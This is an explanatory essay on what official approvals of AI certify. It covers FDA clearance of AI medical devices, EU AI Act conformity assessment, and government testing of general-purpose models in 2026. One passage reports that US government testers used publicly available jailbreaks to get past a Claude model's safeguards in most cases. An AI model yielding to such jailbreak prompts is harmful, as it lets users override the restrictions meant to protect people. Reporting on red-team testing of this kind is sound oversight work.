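In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to find out how often authorised AI has been tested for its effect on patients' health. They listed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They then searched the FDA's public summaries for links to trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, and searched the medical literature for published results.

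Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, could be linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time instead of analysing old records. Twelve of the 34 trials had posted results. In three trials, the main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28, it was accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and about three-quarters of the trials enrolled 500 people or fewer.

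Abulibdeh and colleagues' count of three devices with patient-outcome trials is probably too low. They relied heavily on trial numbers in FDA summaries, could not open every summary, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public information on the 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 and found 53 with a prospective clinical study, including 12 with a randomised trial. That is more prospective studies than Abulibdeh and colleagues found, among fewer devices. The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper treats three as the number "actually tested", which their method cannot establish. But even if they found only one in ten of the devices with patient-outcome trials, the true share would still be about 2%.

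Evidence of accuracy is more common, though much of it is hard for outsiders to assess. Windecker and colleagues found that companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (55.9%), stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%), and not said either way for the remaining 180. About half of the summaries for the 505 did not give the study's design. Where they did, companies had mostly tested the software on existing patient data, as Aidoc did with its stored scans.

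Public summaries of cleared devices often omit basic results too. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 24.0% had a summary that gave sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device catches. Summaries gave specificity, the share of healthy cases that the device correctly identifies as healthy, for 22.0% of devices, and patient outcomes for only three devices, under 1%. A hospital choosing between two cleared products could easily find that neither summary contained the figures it needed.

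Accuracy figures also don't show how useful a device will be in a particular hospital. If one scan in ten shows bleeding, an alarm with BriefCase's 94% sensitivity and 92% specificity will be right in about 57% of its alerts. If only one in fifty does, about 19% will be right, and radiologists may start to ignore it. Even a correct alert helps the patient only if it leads somebody to act sooner.

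### Does it work equally well for everyone?

Public summaries contain little information on whether a device works equally well for different groups. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, and on age subgroups for 23.2%. Fewer summaries give separate performance results for each subgroup. Of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 49 had such results by sex (7.1%), 37 by age (5.4%) and 17 by race or ethnicity (2.5%). Abulibdeh and colleagues found a similar shortage in their 34 registered trials, of which five reported subgroup results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language.

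These gaps don't show that the devices are biased, but the pulse oximeter shows that a cleared device can work worse for some patients for decades. An oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much light gets through, but skin pigment also absorbs light. Oximeters are not usually AI products, but the FDA reviews medical ones through the same 510(k) route, and their makers do test them on people.

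Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The issue attracted wide attention in 2020, when a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood (also cited in Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*). In one group of patients whose oximeters gave reassuring readings of 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A doctor relying on the reading could withhold oxygen from a patient who needed it.

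A single accuracy target can hide differences in accuracy between groups of patients. In 2013 the FDA recommended that a standard fingertip oximeter's typical error, calculated across all test volunteers' readings, be no more than three percentage points. It also recommended that at least 15% of the volunteers, and no fewer than two, have dark skin. Suppose a company follows this advice and its device has an error of two points for the lighter-skinned 85% and five points for the darker-skinned 15%. The usual formula, which takes the square root of the average squared error, gives √(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 5²), or about 2.7 points. The device meets the target even though its error is two and a half times as large for darker-skinned volunteers. An AI company can unintentionally hide a similar difference by reporting one sensitivity figure for all patients.

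Many companies did not publicly show that they had followed even the voluntary 2013 guidance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched oximeter clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, as Sleep Review reported. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, and proposed broader testing in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The clearances had been evidence that oximeters were accurate on average, but doctors had no good way to learn from them that this accuracy did not extend to some of their patients.

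### What recalls show

If thin evidence lets bad products through, devices with less testing should be recalled more often, and two recent studies give some support for this. A recall does not always mean that the company withdraws the product, since it may fix the fault with a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall, adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

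Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, of which companies had recalled 43. The simple comparison looks striking:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated not to exist | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

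Much of the difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and they may also be less likely to have a clinical study. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other features, devices with no information about a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under their model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference or a large one. They counted this as evidence of higher risk because the estimated probability that the true ratio was above one was at least 80%, which is a fairly lenient threshold.

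Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much. They included problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale. If weak testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, then adjusting for the problems removes part of the effect of weak testing on recalls. Together, the two studies make it more likely than not that devices without reported clinical testing are riskier, but they don't establish how much riskier.

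Recalls are an imperfect measure because they depend on someone noticing a fault and acting on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to deal with them, in which case some of their recalls are signs that oversight is working. Lee and colleagues estimate that 91.8% of devices go five years without a recall. This is mildly reassuring, but software that misses a few more tumours than it should might never prompt a complaint.

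### How much testing is enough?

Defenders of the 510(k) route can reasonably say that many AI tools don't need a trial of patient outcomes. For example, software might outline the heart on a scan, saving a technician ten minutes, with a doctor checking the outline afterwards. Even if it reduced deaths among these patients from 5.0% to 4.9%, a conventional trial would need around 760,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It makes more sense to check that the outlines are accurate.

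Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, the first author of a 2024 study that criticised the lack of clinical validation, told MedTech Dive that many of the devices "legally did not need" clinical validation data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that companies reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of the AI devices and relied on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate. Relying on similarity may be adequate for a minor change to a measuring tool. It is harder to justify for software that decides which patient a doctor sees first, and harder still for software that makes a diagnosis without a doctor.

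Information left out of a public summary may still have been in the application. The company usually writes the summary, while officials see a much longer file and can ask for more. The finding that 24.0% of devices had a published sensitivity figure therefore measures disclosure, and the FDA could have seen test results for a far larger share. Abulibdeh and colleagues told AuntMinnie that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but added that doctors cannot read the agency's private reports (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

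Software that hospitals have used without clearance gives some idea of what review might prevent. One example is a widely used model from the medical records company Epic, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that when outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. An FDA reviewer who saw those figures would probably have challenged the model's accuracy. One bad product can't show how much safer cleared software is on average, but it is a reason to prefer some outside examination to none.

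### Privacy, consent and redress

For decision-support software, the FDA focuses on clinical validity and transparency, and companies that handle patients' records have to consider federal health privacy law separately (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The FDA does examine the cybersecurity of internet-connected devices, which helps prevent data theft, but it doesn't decide whether a company should have the data or what else the company may do with them. Clearance also doesn't require a hospital to tell patients that AI has analysed their scans, or to offer them an alternative.

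A 510(k) application includes the proposed labels, instructions and enough advertising to describe the device and its intended use, so officials see some of what the company plans to tell buyers. The law also forbids labelling that is "false or misleading in any particular". But the FDA doesn't clear each later advertisement, and a company's marketing can come to differ from the use the agency reviewed.

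Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, which can help officials find a fault and trace who is responsible. This does not guarantee compensation for an injured patient, and premarket approval can block some lawsuits against the manufacturer.

The table below applies the eight standards to AI devices that have 510(k) clearance or premarket approval. Patients count as users, even when a doctor operates the device. Bystanders would include patients whose scans drop down the queue when an alert moves another patient's scan up.

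| Standard | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| User safety | Checked by comparison with an older product | Checked on evidence about this device |
| Bystander safety | Not covered by a separate test | Not covered by a separate test |
| Real benefit | Often checked for accuracy; effect on patients' health usually not covered | Checked, usually with clinical trials |
| Fairness across groups | Checked for some devices; no general requirement for separate results | Checked for some devices; no general requirement for equal performance |
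| Privacy | Not covered, apart from cybersecurity | Not covered, apart from cybersecurity |
| Consent and notice | Not covered for patients in ordinary care | Not covered for patients in ordinary care |
| Honest marketing | Checked for proposed labelling and intended use; later advertising not covered | Checked for proposed labelling and intended use; later advertising mostly not covered |
| Accountability with redress | Compensation not covered; separate rules require reports of harm | Compensation not covered; separate rules require reports of harm |

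## What does conformity with the EU AI Act certify?

For most AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, conformity with the AI Act means that the company selling the system has checked it against the Act's requirements and declares that it meets them. The requirements cover bias and other threats to fundamental rights, which a California driverless car permit covers very little. An outside body examines the system only in some cases, mainly when it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Companies don't have to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products.

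### Which systems are high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies systems mainly by the uses their makers intend. The same text-reading model could be subject to the high-risk rules in recruitment software but not in a recipe app.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment area includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

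A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment. AI that checks brain scans for bleeding, for example, will usually qualify as a medical device. The Act leaves driverless cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved machinery out of the Act's procedure as well.

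A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, but one that ranks applicants would not be, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons and register the system, and officials can ask for the reasons later. A company that reads the exemption too broadly could therefore skip the conformity assessment without outside agreement. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission has released draft guidelines on the exemption's limits.

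### How hiring software reaches the market

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications. Under the postponed rules, it first has to set up a risk management process, in which it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the software against measures it has chosen in advance. It might change the scoring, for example, after finding that the software marks down people with gaps in their work history, which would disadvantage many mothers. Some risk will remain, and the Act requires the company, in the case of hiring software, to judge that this risk is acceptable.

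The company's training and test data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for and address biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Finding such biases can require sensitive information, since a company that does not know applicants' ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets companies use this information to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough, as long as they protect it and delete it afterwards.

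The company then writes technical documentation, builds logging into the software, and gives employers instructions that state the software's accuracy and known limitations. It must design the software so that a recruiter can understand a score, disregard it or stop using the system. This allows human oversight, but a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 500 applications may still follow the scores. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Software that agreed with expert recruiters 70% of the time could conform if the company could justify that level for the software's purpose.

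Next comes the conformity assessment. Hiring software follows Annex VI of the Act, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the set of internal procedures by which it controls its work, meets the Act's requirements.
2. The provider examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the software complies.
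3. The provider verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

Nobody outside the company has to see the software, the documentation or the test results before sale. Following the procedure may still help an honest company discover problems it would otherwise have missed, but a careless company also assesses its own compliance.

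Under Article 47, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, stating under its sole responsibility that the software conforms to the Act. If the software processes personal data, as hiring software does, the company also declares that the software complies with EU data protection law. The company keeps the declaration available to officials for ten years.

Article 48 then requires the CE marking, the same two letters found on toys and phone chargers. Software can carry a digital version. A company that applies the marking takes legal responsibility for the claim that its product conforms. Some assessments are the responsibility of a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. In those cases, the body's identification number follows the letters. Hiring software will have only the letters, so an observer can quickly see that the company did the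 assessment itself.

Finally, the company registers the software in a public EU database. No official has to approve the entry before sales begin. The entry describes the software's purpose and basic logic, and includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant or a journalist could learn more from it than from many FDA summaries, although the technical documentation and full test results stay private.

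If the company later modifies the software substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Software that keeps learning after sale can change without a new assessment if the company planned for those changes and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA can similarly approve a plan for future changes, but no official approves the plan for hiring software.

### Where an outside body takes part

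For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and policing, the provider always assesses its own system. Under *Article 43*, this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the amended text).

The exception is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards with a special legal effect) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

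A shortage of standards makes outside examination more likely for biometric systems, because their makers have none to apply. Oddly, it doesn't do the same for hiring software, whose makers assess themselves even if no standard exists to guide them.

When a notified body does take part, it reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and may have access to the training and test data. It can ask for more tests and must run tests itself if the provider's own don't satisfy it. None of the permits in the previous sections guarantees as much direct testing. The notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a biometric system and five for a regulated product, while California's deployment permit has no end date.

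For regulated products, the procedure depends on the product law. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, the same assessment will also cover the AI requirements. But some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, and the Digital Omnibus confirms that this option remains when the product includes high-risk AI. To use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

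*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces how assigning systems to these procedures changes the requirements that assessment bodies must meet, and identifies regulatory blind spots. Companies also generally choose and pay the notified body, which gives it a reason to keep them as customers. Outside assessment can fail, as when a notified body certified a manufacturer whose breast implants turned out to contain industrial silicone.

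Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces the provision). The legislators' reason for limiting outside assessment, at least at first, was mainly practical. They wrote in the Act's preamble that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are of a different nature. That is a fair reason to wait, but it means that self-assessment of hiring software does not reflect a finding that it is less dangerous.

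### The presumption of conformity

Much of the Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which a software engineer cannot test directly. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and, if it accepts their work, cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. A system that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request for AI standards links this presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity.

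The Act requires, for example, that training data be sufficiently representative. A standard could specify how to compare the applicants in a dataset with the people likely to apply for the job, and what to record. If the company follows the standard, an official who still thinks the data unrepresentative has to show why. Standards are voluntary, so the company may legally use its own method instead, but it then has to explain why that method is good enough.

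The presumption of conformity can be wrong, and officials can rebut it. But an understaffed authority will probably look first at companies that ignored the standards, so in practice the standards may determine how much companies must do about bias.

### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

It is harder to write a standard for discrimination than for how hot a toaster may get. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men meet one of the employer's requirements. Software that applies the requirement without mistakes in either group would still pass women at only two-thirds of the men's rate. To pass 50 from each group, it would have to accept ten women who don't meet the requirement and turn away ten men who do.

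Which result is fair depends on the requirement. The unequal rates may be justified if it is a licence to practise medicine, but if it is an unbroken work history, they may amount to indirect discrimination, which EU law allows only when the employer pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts decide this on the facts of each case. A standard can specify how to measure the gap between the rates, but no committee can decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable for each job.

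Defenders of standards can accept all of this and reply that a standard can require the company to measure the gap, record its reasons and tell the employer, without giving the answer itself. Equality law still applies to the employer. Without standards, each provider would choose its own measure and would be tempted to pick the one that makes its product look best. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission also argues that standards help companies understand what they need to do and authorities know what to check.

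This reply is convincing for standards about process, but less so if a standard sets a threshold or lists measures that a company may treat as sufficient, because the committee has then made part of the moral decision. Even under a process standard, someone has to make that decision. For hiring software, the provider does, and no outsider reviews its judgement about acceptable risk before sale.

It therefore matters who writes the standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does this. In July 2025 a complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not required the two organisations to publish the names of the committee's members or whose interests they represented. The minutes were not public, and the complainant said that big technology companies prevailed.

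The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record that accompanies a reply from the European Commission (2026). She still asked the Commission for more openness, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. Consumer representatives took part in the committee's work, and the outcome does not establish that companies captured it. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to the first standard from the beginning and thinks it will strengthen safeguards against unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a standards committee can decide how much discrimination to tolerate without the public debate and vote that a legislature would have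 to hold.

### The case for treating AI as a product

The European Commission justifies using product-safety law partly by what happens after sale. It says providers stay responsible for a product throughout its life, monitoring it, reporting serious incidents and correcting faults. Authorities can use the documentation that providers had to write to investigate whether the use of AI broke the law. Anti-discrimination law existed long before the AI Act, but a rejected applicant who suspected biased software had little chance of finding out how it worked.

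National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can demand documentation and data, and in some circumstances source code. They can order a provider to fix a system, withdraw it or recall it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A false declaration therefore carries more risk than the written statements a robotaxi company makes in Arizona, at least if authorities use these powers.

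I doubt they can use them well in hiring, because the harm is hard to see, unlike a toaster fire. Suppose hiring software passes 30 of every 100 qualified men but only 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. It rejects 76 of those women, and it would have rejected 70 even at the men's rate. None of them can tell from her own rejection that anything went wrong, so few will complain.

The Act partly addresses this. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and applicants can ask for an explanation of some decisions. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority and use it to look for patterns that no individual could see. Public employers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These measures make the Act more than a self-certification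 scheme, but they depend on authorities having enough staff and interest to investigate.

Some lawyers think the Act already demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic. If compliance is very expensive, small companies may abandon useful products, and outside assessment would add to the cost. This is a good argument against examining every system in detail, but it doesn't make a company's assessment of its own product stronger evidence.

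Under Article 82 of the Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to address that risk. So the EU's legislators did not regard conformity as proof that a system respects people's rights.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks.

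Hiring software that is lawfully on the EU market before 2 December 2027, including further copies of the same model, can stay on sale without a conformity assessment until its maker significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030. In 2029, an employer might therefore find two similar products on the market, one with a CE marking under the Act and one that legally needs none. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before 2 December 2027, though software that changes often may not keep it for long.

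Only one harmonised standard exists, and the others were still in development in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They then published EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A company can use the standard to organise its testing for bias, but following it does not show how biased the product is.

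EU states have been able to designate notified bodies for the Act since August 2025. It is unclear how many they have designated, if any. The official list of categories for describing what each body may assess came only in July 2026, with the Digital Omnibus. As a temporary measure, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if a state has checked their independence and competence in AI. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

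The AI Act does not require any company to put a CE marking on an AI system before December 2027. The articles on the declaration of conformity and the marking took effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and oblige providers to apply the marking. It is unclear whether any company has used the marking early. An AI product with a CE marking today will normally have it under another law, such as the one on medical devices, and that marking is not evidence that anyone has assessed the product against the AI Act.

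The table below shows what conformity will cover once the rules apply. The first column describes hiring software that its provider assesses, and the second describes a biometric system that a notified body assesses. People who operate the system count as users, and the applicants or passers-by it evaluates count as bystanders.

| Standard | Provider assesses itself | Notified body assesses |
|---|---|---|
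| User safety | Declared | Checked |
| Bystander safety | Declared, including risks to fundamental rights | Checked, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Real benefit | Declared for accuracy; wider benefit not covered | Checked for accuracy; wider benefit not covered |
| Fairness across groups | Declared for work against bias; no fixed limit on differences between groups | Checked for work against bias; no fixed limit on differences between groups |
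| Privacy | Declared | Declared |
| Consent and notice | Not covered; separate rules require notice but give no general right to refuse | Not covered; separate rules require notice in many cases |
| Honest marketing | Declared for the instructions and stated accuracy; advertising not covered | Checked for the instructions and stated accuracy; advertising not covered |
| Accountability with redress | Declared for logs and a named responsible company; compensation not covered | Checked for logs and records; compensation not covered |

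## Has anyone approved the chatbots and general-purpose models on sale?

In the United States and the European Union, companies don't need official approval to release a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. American officials test some of the most powerful models before release, and EU law gives model makers certain duties, but neither the tests nor the duties lead to a permit. China comes closer to requiring approval, because companies must register a public chatbot before launch and officials can refuse the registration.

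A company may need a regulator's permission to sell a product built on a general-purpose model. Software that detects bleeding on brain scans, for example, needs FDA clearance whatever model it runs on, but the clearance applies to that software, not to the model in general.

### No federal licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement for releasing AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. An ordinary chatbot on sale in the United States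 therefore has what von Wright called weak permission.

The order set up a voluntary framework instead. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The government uses a classified benchmark of cybersecurity ability to decide which models are covered.

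Some states require developers to disclose more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

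Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. No official has to approve the summary before the release, but the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot to one user would fall far below the law's threshold for such risk.

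### What government testers look for

The federal government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 the centre agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that the centre had announced similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

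CAISI describes this work as measurement. Its director, Chris Fall, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but someone still has to decide how much of that ability is too much. According to NIST's website, the centre also assesses Chinese models that are already public, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so those assessments cannot serve as approval for release.

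CAISI does not appear to have said publicly whether it ever declares a model safe. When the UK government set up CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, it said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

A model can do badly in a government test and still go on sale. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested the abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cyber-attacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Other models of the time had the same weakness, and Anthropic was free to release this one. The tests had no pass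 mark, so the fact that the US government had tested Claude before release did not mean that the model had passed.

### Did the government approve GPT-5.6?

In June 2026, OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models to the public but, at the government's request, first released them to about 20 partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved each partner individually, although OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

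Two weeks later, an anonymous source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, after more testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official disputed this, saying in a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

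By then the story had spread, often in more official-sounding words. Nair (2026) wrote in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* that the Commerce Department "has approved" the launch, but also warned that Reuters, which ran the story, could not immediately verify the report. In Stan's headline, OpenAI won "clearance". Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had "approved a broad rollout", and Holmberg (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had "cleared the launch". All four stories drew on Axios, so they are not separate confirmations. AlgeriaTech, a small news site, later advised businesses to ask sellers whether a model had "cleared pre-release government review", which would mean treating a voluntary test as a credential.

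Too few cases like this have come to light to show that the press or AI companies regularly present testing as approval. When OpenAI announced the limited preview, it described a government request but did not claim that officials had endorsed the models.

The journalists may also have had a point. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after signing the order that disclaimed any licensing, the administration imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the market. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created an involuntary system of preapproval.

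The critics have a good case about the pressure, because a company that has just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market can't easily refuse a request to wait. But if this was a licence, nobody outside knows what standards a model had to meet to get it. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked the president to release the framework's standards and requirements. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers.

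The end of the restrictions on GPT-5.6 is perhaps slight evidence about its cybersecurity risks, because officials were worried about hacking and would probably have kept objecting if the extra tests had alarmed them. It is hardly evidence about privacy or fairness, which nobody involved is reported to have raised. The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could use secret criteria to favour one company over another. A delay or release might then reflect politics more than the model itself.

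### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons.
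2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

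In December the companies (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the 31st (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company can truthfully announce in January that it has an outside auditor even if the auditor has not yet found anything.

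A finished audit would be more informative, particularly if the company published it. But under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. A company might reliably detect when a model helps with cyber-attacks and still tolerate more of that help than the public would accept. Companies can also release a model without signing the accord, so signing it is not a form of permission.

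### The European Union's duties and code

Unlike the high-risk systems in the previous section, general-purpose models do not get a CE marking under the EU AI Act. Their providers have had separate duties since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

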